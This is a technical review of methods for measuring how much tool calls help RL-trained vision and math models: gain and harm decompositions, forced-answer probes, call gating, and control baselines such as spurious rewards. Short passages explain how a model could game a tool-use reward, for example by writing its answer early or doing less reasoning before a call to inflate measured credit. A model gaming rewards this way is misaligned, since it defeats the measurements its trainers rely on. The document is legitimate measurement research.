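*V* = ∫ |*G*(*t*) − *G*(0)| d*t*

tool contribution ratio = *V* / (*U* + *V*)

The Explain stage looks at which questions changed. Call a question a failure if the checkpoint gets it wrong without tools, and a success if it gets it right. The gap equals the share of questions that are failures but come out right when the tool is available, minus the share that are successes but come out wrong. Separating the questions with a tool call from those without one gives four terms:

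*G* = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

The schema is the tool's description in the prompt. The two schema terms cover questions whose result changed even though the model did not call the tool.

The Diagnose stage splits each term into a product of three factors. Mass is the share of questions that are failures (or successes), policy is how often the model calls a tool (or doesn't) on those questions, and quality is how often the result then changes.

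- Call gain = *P*(failure) × *P*(call | failure) × *P*(right | call, failure)
- Schema gain = *P*(failure) × *P*(no call | failure) × *P*(right | no call, failure)
- Call harm = *P*(success) × *P*(call | success) × *P*(wrong | call, success)
- Schema harm = *P*(success) × *P*(no call | success) × *P*(wrong | no call, success)

### An example with 100 questions

The later checkpoint in the example above answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without tools. When the tool is available, it makes a call on 20 of the 40 questions it failed without tools and gets 8 of those right. It also gets 2 of the other 20 right without making a call. Of the 60 questions it answered correctly without tools, it makes a call on 30 and gets 5 of those wrong, and it gets 1 of the other 30 wrong without making a call.

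| Term | Mass × policy × quality | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Call gain | 40/100 × 20/40 × 8/20 | +8 points |
| Schema gain | 40/100 × 20/40 × 2/20 | +2 points |
| Call harm | 60/100 × 30/60 × 5/30 | −5 points |
| Schema harm | 60/100 × 30/60 × 1/30 | −1 point |

The call rate is 50%, but the net gain is only 4 points. Of the 50 rollouts with a call, 33 end in a right answer, but the model also answers 25 of those 33 correctly without the tool. A researcher who read only the traces with calls might credit the tool with all 33.

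The three factors help explain why a term changes. If further training halved the number of failures to 20 while policy and quality stayed the same, call gain would fall from 8 points to 4. The model would still use the tool just as well, but it would have fewer mistakes left to fix.

### Results on two vision models

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B with one tool, which crops and enlarges part of an image. Only Qwen3-VL had trained with this tool before. The reward depended only on the final answer. The researchers tested the starting models and 20 later checkpoints of each on six benchmarks that require seeing fine detail.

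| Measure, start → end of training | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Tool-free accuracy | 48.4% → 63.4% | 53.0% → 69.3% |
| Tool-available accuracy | 41.9% → 65.4% | 61.2% → 74.2% |
| Gap, from unrounded figures | −6.4 → +2.0 points | +8.3 → +4.9 points |
| Failures fixed, when the model made a call | 9.7% → 13.2% | 41.1% → 36.6% |
| Successes broken, when the model made a call | 39.8% → 4.4% | 15.7% → 6.8% |

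The tool contribution ratio was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL (95% interval roughly 0.20 to 0.41) and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL (roughly 0.10 to 0.31). The paper concludes that tool-free improvement accounts for over 70% of the learning progress. However, the ratio ignores whether changes are positive or negative, so 0.22 does not mean that 22% of Qwen3-VL's improvement came from the tool. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose by 16.3 points without the tool and by 13.0 points with the tool available, so the tool-induced change was negative. The tool still helped at the end of training, but by less than at the start.

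For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool-induced part was a gain of 8.4 points. Of these, 6.4 brought the model back to its tool-free level, and only the remaining 2.0 are an advantage from having the tool. Most of the model's reduction in harm came from the schema term, meaning that the tool's description in the prompt interfered less with direct answers. In Qwen3-VL, the reduction was mainly in call harm.

In both models, the drop in broken successes is far larger than the uncertainty. The changes in how often calls fixed failures are less clear, because the intervals at the start and end of training overlap. The paper describes this as learning to "safely coexist" with the tool instead of mastering it.

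### The hardest failures

The quality of tool calls on problems the model fails without tools is hard to compare over time. As the model improves, the remaining failures get harder, so its tool use could be improving even if its success rate on them stays constant.

The researchers therefore also followed the questions that each starting model had failed without the tool. On this fixed set, the share of calls that ended in a right answer rose substantially, but the set includes questions that the model later learned to answer without the tool. On the questions that it still failed without the tool, the share rose only slightly. This second test is demanding because it excludes every question that the model learned to answer on its own, but it is the right test of whether training extended what the tool could add.

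For Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers examined 370 such persistent failures from three benchmarks that the final model also got wrong with the tool available. The model had not called the tool in 271 of them. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of 100 of these and judged that the model should have called the tool in 82. In the 99 cases with a call, the model had cropped the wrong region 52 times and misread a good crop 37 times. In the other 10, the image was hard to read even when enlarged.

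If the sample is representative, missed tool calls account for about 60% of the 370 errors, or roughly 220. More calls alone would probably not have fixed many of these. At the model's overall rate of fixing failures, 13.2%, calling the tool in every case would have fixed about 30.

### What the four terms leave open

The decomposition is arithmetically exact, but it does not prove that a tool call caused the change that followed it. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers evaluate tools and reusable skills, explains that the model decides whether to call a tool during the run, and that this decision may depend on the same chance events as the answer. For example, a better initial line of reasoning might lead both to a call and to the right answer. Measuring what one call contributes requires comparing continuations with and without the call from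 the same point in the run.

The MED researchers checked whether the crops were relevant by collecting all 269 cases of call gain at the final checkpoints and having two PhD students and Gemini-3-Pro judge whether the crop had helped. The human and AI verdicts were both positive in 93.0% of Qwen3-VL's cases and 63.4% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Up to 37% of Qwen2.5-VL's call gain may therefore have had some other cause.

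Borderline questions also inflate both gain and harm, though the effects of chance cancel out of the net gap on average. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, with or without the tool. In one pair of independent runs, the question will count as a gain a quarter of the time and as a harm a quarter of the time, even though the tool has no effect. Zhang makes the same general point about paired counts of gains and losses. In the MED tests, the models always picked the most likely next token, which removes most sampling noise, but the change of prompt alone could still flip a borderline answer. If training leaves fewer borderline questions, gain and harm will both shrink, as they did in both models late in training. Sampling several answers per question under each condition would show how much of the decline this explains.

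### Training without the tool

Tool-free accuracy is a poor reference if practicing with a tool changes how well a model answers without it. MED tested this by repeating the training with the tool removed. Qwen2.5-VL finished at 64.4% tool-free accuracy when trained without the tool and 63.6% when trained with it. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 67.8% and 68.1%. Averaged over all checkpoints, tool-free accuracy differed by less than two points between the two kinds of training. The tool-free gains therefore did not depend on practice with the tool, and training with the tool did not noticeably harm the models' ability to work without it.

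Call harm in Qwen3-VL fell in much the same way when the model trained without access to the tool. General improvement is enough to explain this decline, so it is weak evidence that Qwen3-VL learned to use the tool more safely. In a third variant, a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that involved a tool call increased both call gain and call harm in Qwen2.5-VL, mostly because the model made more calls.

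In two other studies, models trained with a tool scored slightly higher without it than models trained without one. Helm and Gurevych (2026), in *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four sets of image questions. The model scored 72.6% after training without a zoom tool. After training with the tool and one of three rewards for using it, the model scored 73.4–73.7% without the tool and 74.3–75.4% with it. Kim and colleagues' model had nearly stopped zooming by the end of ordinary training. It scored 59.2%, compared with 58.1% for a version that could never zoom during training. They suggest that early tool use serves as scaffolding by giving the model richer experience to learn from. Differences of about a point could also come from variation between training runs.

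All the MED results come from one crop-and-zoom tool and two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The tool only enlarges an image that the model has already seen, so it can add less than a search engine or a code interpreter. The effect of tools also depends on the training data. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples with the longest reasoning before each call, then applied the same reinforcement learning. Access to tools raised this model's accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the full set by 2.7 points. Without tools, the two models had nearly the same accuracy, at 68.6% and 68.9%.

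### Calls on questions the model can already answer

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with two finished agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to process images and do calculations. They ran each agent normally and again with a prompt that forbade code. They also trained a separate text-only model on data from DeepEyesV2's sources, with the tool calls rewritten as ordinary reasoning. They tested on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, printed text, charts and mathematics.

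Their four measures cover only the questions where the normal agent called a tool. Each measure is the share of those questions with a particular pair of results, so the four add up to 100%. The table gives the comparison with the same agent without tools, along with the values for the 100-question example.

| Measure | Result without tools | Result with a call | Example | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
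| TRR | Right | Right | 50% | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| TFR | Wrong | Wrong | 24% | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| TER | Wrong | Right | 16% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| TIR | Right | Wrong | 10% | 9.4% | 4.0% |

MED's call gain is TER times the call rate, and its call harm is TIR times the call rate. The sum of TRR and TIR is the share of calls made on questions the agent answered correctly without tools, which was 62% for DeepEyesV2 and 75% for Thyme. In both agents, corrections and new errors were nearly equal in number. Results were similar in the comparison with the text-only model.

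A tool call can look useful even when the model could have answered correctly without it. Guo and colleagues had a judge identify traces where the tool returned new, correct information and the agent used it properly. Without tools, DeepEyesV2 still solved 59.7% of these questions and Thyme 79.4%. In another test, they kept DeepEyesV2's calls but replaced the results with an empty placeholder. Its accuracy fell from 88.1% to 87.1% on a set of chart questions, but by four points on one of the mathematics benchmarks.

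The paper's most striking figures are weaker evidence. Of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of the two alternatives without tools, and for Thyme it was 96.0%. Counting two alternatives raises the overlap, and the tool-free version of DeepEyesV2 alone solved about 85% of these questions. The Thyme figure is even weaker evidence about tools because Thyme called one on only 804 questions, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. At least 95% of the questions that Thyme solved involved no tool call, so its figure mostly compares direct answers with other direct answers.

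### When removing the tool is an unfair baseline

Some tasks are impossible without the tool. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) tests a text-only model on questions about images, which the model can see only through a visual tool. Without the tool, its score measures how well it guesses from general knowledge. A large gap between its scores with and without the tool shows that the task requires the tool, but an untrained model would need it just as much. Only growth in the gap during training could be evidence of learning.

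Training can also widen the gap by lowering accuracy without tools. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), fine-tuning only on traces with tool calls lowered text-only accuracy on a set of competition problems from 54.3% to 34.1%. The model still wrote programs when it had no interpreter, made up their outputs, and often ran out of space. If its accuracy with tools had stayed at 54.3%, the gap would have grown by 20 points without any improvement in tool use. Adding text-only examples to the training data raised text-only accuracy back to 49.0%.

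A large drop in accuracy after removing tools shows that a trained agent relies on them, but not how much they added. *Adaptive Tool Generation with Models as Tools and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that removing an agent's tools lowered its scores on all four of its question sets, in one case from 40.0% to 20.7%. Measuring how much the tools added would also require the tool-free score of the starting model or of a model trained without tools. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) compares its tool-trained models with their starting models and finds that they match on standard benchmarks when neither has tools.

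Leaving the tool description in the prompt while blocking calls also biases the baseline. In the MED study, doing this to the starting models lowered accuracy to 5.8 points below the tool-free level for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 points below it for Qwen3-VL, which had learned to expect the tool. A comparison against this baseline would overstate the benefit of a working tool, because part of the measured gain would only be recovery of the accuracy lost by blocking calls.

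How the tool is presented also affects the starting gap, and therefore the tool-induced part. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.0% without the tool and 74.9% with it in the MED study. In Helm and Gurevych's setup, the same model scored 72.3% without the tool and 15.7% with it. Averaged over their four benchmarks, it started 44 points lower with the tool than without it. After training with their own zoom reward, it was 1.7 points better with the tool. The tool-induced part is thus 46 points, 44 of which only close the initial gap.

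Adding more conditions to the comparison can separate these effects. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) distinguish the accuracy lost to the prompt format, the accuracy lost to the calling procedure, and the accuracy gained by running the tool. When the question contained distracting material, the gain was often smaller than the two losses combined.

### When the agent ignores the tool

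An agent may never call a tool it has available. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, Qwen2.5-VL made no tool calls in 520 training steps. In another run, without any measure to keep tool use going, the average fell from 2.5 calls per rollout to zero by step 7. The call terms are then zero, but accuracy with and without the tool can still differ. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) found that offering an unnecessary tool can stop models from answering questions they could otherwise answer, even when they don't call it. Adding a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers, but somewhat reduced tool use where the tool was needed.

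The same effect probably explains one of Hu and colleagues' results. After reinforcement learning, their model fine-tuned on examples with four or more tool calls used a tool on only 2.2% of chart questions, but its accuracy was 2.1 points lower with tools available than without them. If the calls had caused the whole loss, nearly every one would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

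When a model doesn't call the tool on some questions, the simplest approach is to keep every question in the comparison. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares participants by the group they were assigned to, whether or not they took the treatment. Here it measures the effect of making the tool available, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to enable it. It does not measure the benefit of using the tool, so a helpful tool can look useless if the model rarely calls it.

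Dropping the questions without a tool call selects questions by what the agent did during the test, even if the rule is fixed in advance. In the 100-question example, the tool adds 6 points on the questions with a call and 2 points on the others, but the 6 points may partly reflect which questions and runs led to a call. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a task on which an agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under test. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison, and recommends either fixing such a rule before looking at the results or reporting the cases where the agent didn't use the tool as a separate group.

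Dividing the overall gain by the call rate is no more reliable. It gives 4/0.50 = 8 points per question with a call, but this assumes that the tool has no effect when the model doesn't call it. In the example, having the tool available adds 2 points on the questions without a call.

A better option is to choose the questions in separate pilot runs. A researcher could sample each question several times, keep those on which the agent usually calls the tool, and then compare fresh runs with and without it. Before reinforcement learning, *ToolVision* (2026) runs each question repeatedly with and without tools, and counts the right answers that involved a tool call and the right answers from runs without tools. In training, successful tool use earns a bonus of 0.5 on questions with strong evidence that tools help, 0.2 where the evidence is weak, and nothing on ordinary questions.

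## Measuring what a single tool call contributes

Comparing accuracy with and without a tool, as the four-term decomposition does, shows what access to the tool adds to a whole rollout but not which of several calls made the difference. To score each call, researchers apply a forced-answer probe just before it and another just after its output returns. The rollout then continues without the forced answers.

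A call is helpful if the forced answer changes from wrong to right and harmful if it changes from right to wrong. Otherwise the method records no effect.

### Calls that leave the answer unchanged

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song et al., 2026) scored 15,782 calls this way. The calls came from Qwen3-VL-30B, which used six tools, including text recognition, object detection and cropping, to answer multiple-choice questions about images. Of these, 11.8% were helpful, 9.9% were harmful and 78.3% left the forced answer unchanged.

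Helpful calls outnumbered harmful ones by about 300. If the calls came from all 6,348 test questions, that is a net gain of nearly five right answers per 100 questions. The rates also depend on how often the forced answer before a call was wrong. If 35% of those answers were wrong, the calls corrected a third of the wrong ones and changed about 15% of the right ones to wrong.

The researchers then tested whether the agent could do without most of its calls. They trained a small classifier as a gate to predict from the rollout text whether a proposed call would help. When the gate rejected a call, the software returned a fixed message instead of running the tool. A gate trained on a separate set of image questions cut calls from 2.73 to 1.00 per question, while average accuracy went from 70.8% to 71.2%. This result is better evidence of redundant calls than the 78.3% because it compares final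 answers.

A gate trained on the test benchmarks raised accuracy to 72.5%. But its training data had almost exactly as many questions as four of the five test sets, so the data probably included most of the test questions.

For a larger model, accuracy was 74.4% under the strictest gate, which left only 0.05 calls per question, and 75.2% at 1.34 calls, so the tools added less than one percentage point in that setup. A call can improve the forced answer but not the final one, partly because a model about to use a tool may not have finished thinking. If the gate refuses the call, the model can look at the original image again and may still find the answer.

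Liu and colleagues define the ideal measure as the probability of a correct final answer if the call is executed minus the probability if it is skipped, much like the effect of a verification step. A single rollout shows only one of these two outcomes. Forcing an answer is a substitute that takes less compute, but it compares the call with stopping immediately, whereas a model that skips the call would usually continue working.

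### Reasoning after the call

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, turned the before-and-after comparison into a training reward for models that process images with code. The value of a call is

Δ = *r*(*a*₂) − *r*(*a*₁),

where *a*₁ is the forced answer before the call and *a*₂ the forced answer after it. The score *r* is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the checking program cannot read the answer. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one therefore earns 2.

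In this method, the model reasons about the tool's output before giving *a*₂. Suppose the model pauses halfway through a sum to crop an image, gets a useless crop, and then finishes the sum correctly. Δ is 2 even though the crop contributed nothing. Feng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that Δ measures the value of the whole tool branch: the code, the returned image and the reasoning that follows. A fairer baseline would let the model reason for a similar length without the tool before giving *a*₁.

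Using the difference between the two scores as the reward prevents one kind of reward hacking. If the reward were their sum, the model could get a higher reward by writing its answer early, so that both probes copy it. With the difference, the two scores cancel. In tests on five benchmarks, average accuracy was 72.0% with the difference and 67.5% with the sum.

But the model could also raise Δ by writing less before the call, which would make *a*₁ wrong more often. Anyone who uses Δ to track tool use during training should therefore also plot the accuracy of *a*₁. If that accuracy falls, calls may seem more valuable only because the model does less work before them.

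### A search whose value comes later

Suppose a model has to find the birth year of a bridge's architect. Its first search returns the architect's name, and a second search for that name returns 1931.

| Point in the rollout | Forced answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first search | 1925 (wrong) | 2% |
| After the first search | 1940 (wrong) | 10% |
| After the second search | 1931 (right) | 95% |

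The forced-answer method labels the first search as having no effect and the second as helpful, even though the second would probably have failed without the name from the first. A gate trained on these labels would learn to block the first search. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels can miss calls with a delayed benefit, so some of the 78.3% may have been useful.

**Probability of the right answer.** Tracking the probability of the right answer gives the first search some credit: 8 of the 93 percentage points gained, or about 9%. On a logarithmic scale, the first search gets 42% of the total increase, because going from 2% to 10% is a fivefold rise. If the model knew nothing about the architect, the name might not raise the probability at all. Liu and colleagues also tried a label based on probability, but it counts an increase only when the forced answer is right both before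 and after the call, so the first search would still get no credit.

**Scoring calls together.** When a rollout contains several calls, Feng and colleagues take *a*₁ before the first and *a*₂ after the last. The two searches score 2 as a pair, but a useless third search would share the credit. A researcher can divide the credit by testing every combination of calls. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 2% with neither search, 10% with only the first, 5% with only the second and 95% with both. The first search adds 8 percentage points alone and 90 when added to the second, an average of 49. The second adds 3 points alone and 85 when added to the first, an average of 44. Each search's average over all orders is called its Shapley value.

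Testing the second search alone requires the model to write a new query without seeing the first result, because the original query contains the architect's name. The number of combinations also doubles with each additional call, so the method is practical only for short rollouts.

Resampling can measure the contribution of a tool call, as it can for a verification step. It compares complete continuations from just after the call with complete continuations from just before it, where the call is blocked. If 90% of continuations after the first search end in a right answer, and only 20% do when that search is blocked, the search raises the success rate by 70 percentage points. This method estimates the ideal measure directly and includes delayed benefits, but it requires many extra rollouts for every call.

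**Necessary evidence.** Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, reward a model for collecting the facts a question requires. Before the main training, a teacher model reads the trained model's early rollouts and writes a path of *N* steps for each question. Each step has a goal, a tool and a fact to extract. A judge then compares new rollouts with the path, and the reward is

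*R* = [(1 − λ)*I* + λ*G* − λ*M* − μ*D*] / *N*.

Here *I* is the number of required facts that appear in the model's reasoning, and *G* is the number of goals that at least one call matched. *M* is the number of calls that match no goal, and *D* is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. The weights λ and μ are constants.

In the bridge example, *N* is 2. With λ = 0.5, a rollout that finds the architect's name and then stops earns 0.5, so the first search gets credit even if the final answer is wrong. But a rollout that finds the birth year in one search, on a page about the bridge, might also earn only 0.5 because it skipped a step. The reward measures the judge's rating of how closely a rollout matches the teacher's path, and a call can match that path without affecting the model's answer.

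### Need, use and benefit

It is easy to confuse whether a model needed a tool call, used its result, or benefited from it. The model needed the call if it would have failed without the tool. It used the result if its answer depended on what the tool returned. It benefited if the call made the right answer more likely. For example, a model can need a closer look at an image but crop the wrong region, or it can use a misleading crop and give a worse answer.

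Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, compare three situations at each call to a cropping tool. The model answers at once, after seeing the real crop, or after seeing a random patch of the same size from the same image. As with corrupted tool outputs, replacing the crop tests whether its content matters. If *U* is the probability of the right answer among the options, the two measures are

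*D* = *U*(real crop) − *U*(answer at once)

*E* = *U*(real crop) − average *U*(random patch).

The paper counts a call as needed if *D* exceeds a small threshold and as used if *E* does. It classifies any call that fails at least one of these tests as spurious. The table applies both measures to invented calls, with a threshold of 0.05.

| Call | At once | Random patch | Real crop | *D* | *E* | Result |
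|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarges a sign too small to read | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.55 | Passes both tests |
| Any crop would have helped | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.60 | +0.02 | Spurious |
| Confirms an answer the model already had | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.00 | +0.30 | Spurious |
| Misses the sign the model needed to read | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.02 | Spurious |
| Misleads the model | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.68 | Spurious |

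The calls in the fourth and last rows both count as spurious, even though the model needed a closer look in the fourth and used what it saw in the last. *D* and *E* both measure benefit, but against different baselines. A high spurious-call rate shows that many calls brought no measurable benefit from their content, but not that a closer look was unnecessary.

The paper's training method, CounterCredit, rewards a call if it passes both tests and its rollout is correct, and slightly penalizes every other call. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, 31.4% of the resulting model's calls were spurious, compared with 40.7% for Mini-o3, an earlier model with the same cropping tool. The new model made fewer calls per question (1.78 against 2.50), including fewer that passed both tests (about 1.2 against 1.5). Its share of spurious calls is therefore lower because it made fewer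 spurious calls, not more useful ones. Its accuracy was 89.5%, against 87.4% for Mini-o3, a difference of about four questions out of 191.

The reward uses the same two comparisons as the spurious-call rate, so the model was trained partly to lower that rate, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They also stopped rollouts at the first call and measured ordinary accuracy. For their model, the real crop raised accuracy by 6.8 points over answering immediately and by 11.0 points over a random patch. For a model trained only on final answers, the corresponding differences were −1.1 and 1.7 points. These accuracy differences do not depend on the threshold, but they compare the same three situations.

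The paper also applied TACO's probe to rollouts from its own fine-tuned starting model. On V\*, for 19.4% of the calls that the probe would reward, a random patch would have helped as much. This is direct evidence that a before-and-after difference can credit a call whose content did not matter.

### A bound on reasonable tool use

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) argue that rewarding only final answers makes models call tools too often. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve math problems with a Python interpreter, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, its average number of tool turns on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

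To judge whether this was too many calls, they define tool@1024 as the average maximum number of calls a model requires to reach a correct answer. This appears to mean that they sample 1,024 rollouts per problem, find the correct rollout with the most calls, and average that number over the problems. They compute it on the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning and call it an upper bound on rational tool use. The models trained with reinforcement learning consistently exceeded it.

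Exceeding this bound does not prove that the extra calls are wasted, because the bound describes what the earlier model could do. Suppose that model solves half of the problems with at most three calls each and never solves the other half. If the average leaves out unsolved problems, tool@1024 is 3. After training, the model still makes three calls on the first half but makes ten on the second half and solves some of those problems. Its average is 6.5, more than twice the bound, but it may have needed the extra calls to solve the new problems.

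The comparison also includes all of the trained model's rollouts but only the earlier model's correct ones. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model was right in 40.0% of attempts on the 2024 problems and 23.3% on the 2025 problems, so most of its rollouts failed. If failed rollouts tend to contain more calls, they could push the average over the bound. An average below the bound does not prove efficiency either, because a correct rollout with several pointless calls can raise the bound.

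In a second experiment, which is a better test of waste, Zeng and colleagues continued the training with a penalty of 0.05 per call when the answer was right.

| Test set, 7B model | Calls per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.2 → 0.3 | 92.3% → 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 → 2.3 | 40.0% → 35.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.6 → 2.5 | 23.3% → 24.2% |

On GSM8K (grade-school problems) and AIME 2025, the model made far fewer calls with about the same accuracy. On AIME 2024, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, or 10 of 240 attempts, so some of the lost calls may have been useful there. With eight attempts at each of only 30 problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

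The results show that many calls were avoidable, but those calls may still have affected the earlier model's answers. The penalized model had more training and may have learned to do more in each program or to calculate without one. Blocking calls in the earlier model's own rollouts, as the gate did for image tools, would test whether the calls had an effect there.

### More calls without more benefit

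The clearest evidence that how often a model calls a tool can differ from how much those calls help comes from training runs that share a starting model. Peng and colleagues trained one copy of their fine-tuned model on final answers alone and another with CounterCredit. The last column of the table shows the number of calls multiplied by the share that passed both tests.

| Model, tested on V\* | Accuracy | Calls per question | Spurious calls | Calls per question that passed |
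|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% | 0.32 |
| Trained on final answers | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% | 0.33 |
| Trained with CounterCredit | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% | 1.22 |

The two trained models called the tool almost equally often, but the CounterCredit model made nearly four times as many calls that passed. Training on final answers cut the number of calls by about a third and raised accuracy by 8.4 points, but it didn't change how many calls passed. On a plot of calls per question, the two methods would appear to have taught much the same tool use.

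Kim and colleagues gave the model a bonus for tool calls on spatial questions, which raised the call rate to 100% but barely improved accuracy. The model made about three times as many crops per question as under ordinary training, but the crops overlapped just as much. In another run, they encouraged varied rollouts by adding entropy regularization, which rewards less predictable token choices when the model's choices become too uniform.

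| Training | Call rate at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Bonus for right answers with a call | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularization | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Entropy regularization, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The most accurate model rarely used the tool but needed access to it during training. Under entropy regularization, access added 5.1 points. If only 3% of the final model's rollouts contain a call, those calls can account for at most about three points. Some of the gain must therefore have come from calls made earlier in training, which supports the researchers' idea that early tool use acts as scaffolding. Forced-answer probes on the final model cannot detect the contribution of those earlier calls.

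*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained with different recipes to solve problems with code. The strongest models reasoned longer before each call and made fewer calls, more than 70% of which succeeded. Weaker models called tools more often, with a lower success rate. The paper concludes that fewer, more deliberate calls improve performance.

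This is a correlation, and the models differed in more than their calling habits. A stronger model may need fewer calls because it can do more by itself. Unlike the baseline, the two better recipes also penalized very long outputs, which could have discouraged extra calls. All three recipes gave a bonus of 0.1 per call up to a limit, so the call counts do not show how often the models would call tools if rewarded only for final answers.

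Yu and colleagues also define "success" narrowly, counting a call as successful if it executed correctly. This measure is close to the execution pass rate and has the same weakness, because a program can run and still return a wrong or useless result. Their figures are evidence that the stronger models wrote more reliable code. Showing that each of those calls also contributed more to the answer would require sampling forced answers or complete continuations before and after the calls.

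## Control baselines for the claim that RL created a behavior

Reinforcement learning (RL) may not have created a behavior, even if the trained model shows it often and benefits from it. The starting model may already have had the behavior, or almost any further training might have brought it out. Each control in the table tests one rival explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that would support the rival |
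|---|---|---|
| Sample the starting model heavily, with the same prompt and tools | The behavior was already there but rare | Some rollouts show it |
| Prompt the starting model to show the behavior | The model could already do it but seldom did | It appears when the prompt asks for it |
| Fine-tune the starting model on matched data | Exposure to the training problems was enough | The fine-tuned model shows it as often |
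| Run RL with random or wrong rewards | Training amplifies existing habits, whatever earns the reward | It becomes about as common |
| Search the earlier training data | The model learned it from examples | The data contain such examples |

The controls test different claims. Even if the starting model sometimes shows the behavior, RL may still have made it a hundred times as common. MED also includes training runs without the tool, which are a control for claims about what practice with a tool adds.

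### What zero sightings rule out

If a behavior occurs in a share *p* of rollouts, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent rollouts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A sample of 240 rollouts will miss a behavior with a 0.2% rate about 62% of the time (0.998²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.62). A researcher who then sees it in the trained model could easily mistake it for a new behavior.

If a behavior never appears in *n* rollouts, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *p*, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*. Zero sightings in 240 rollouts therefore rule out only rates above about 1.25%. Lowering the bound to 0.2% takes about 1,500 rollouts, again with no sightings.

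The rule assumes independent rollouts, but rollouts on the same problem may not be. Suppose the behavior occurs in 10% of rollouts on one problem in 50, and never on the others. Its overall rate is still 0.2%, but a sample of eight rollouts on each of 30 problems now misses it 71% of the time. The rule also assumes a perfect detector. If a judge finds only half of the real instances, the bound for 240 rollouts doubles to 2.5%.

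Prompting the starting model can reveal a behavior in a few rollouts that ordinary sampling would take thousands to find. This shows that the model is capable of the behavior, but doesn't show whether it would have done it unprompted.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the effects of RL depend on the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO five times, changing only what earned a reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the MATH-500 problems, and 65.0% of its answers contained Python code. It had no interpreter, so it wrote the programs' outputs itself.

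| What earned a reward | Accuracy gain after 300 steps | Answers with code at step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 points | 47% |
| The starting model's most common answer | +27.1 points | 72% |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 points | 86% |
| Chance (a 50% probability for every response) | +21.4 points | 82% |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 points | 93% |

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are good, yet they raised both accuracy and the share of answers that used code, which eventually reached 95.6%. Correct rewards also greatly increased that share at first, but it then fell below its starting level. A researcher who trained only with correct rewards and stopped early would have attributed the increase in code use to the correct rewards, even though random rewards also produce it.

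GRPO's advantages average to zero within each group, so random rewards should push the model in no particular direction. In the February 2026 version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, which limits how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token has a probability of 0.90. If chance updates take it below 0.72, clipping blocks further decreases but not increases, so on average the token moves back up. The matching upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes this token down in the same way. Tokens the model already favors therefore tend to become more likely, as do the habits they belong to. Without clipping, random rewards did not reproduce the rise in code and accuracy within 650 steps.

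The researchers also used a prompt to make the starting model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Without any training, its accuracy rose 15.0 points to 64.4%, about 70% as much as it rose with random rewards. But code does not explain every gain. When only answers without the word "python" could earn a reward, the format reward stopped helping, while the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500.

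### Different model families, different results

Spurious rewards barely improved the accuracy of Llama and OLMo2 models, and sometimes lowered it. The models also differed in how they used code before RL training.

| Starting model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
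| OLMo2-7B, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | 36.8% |

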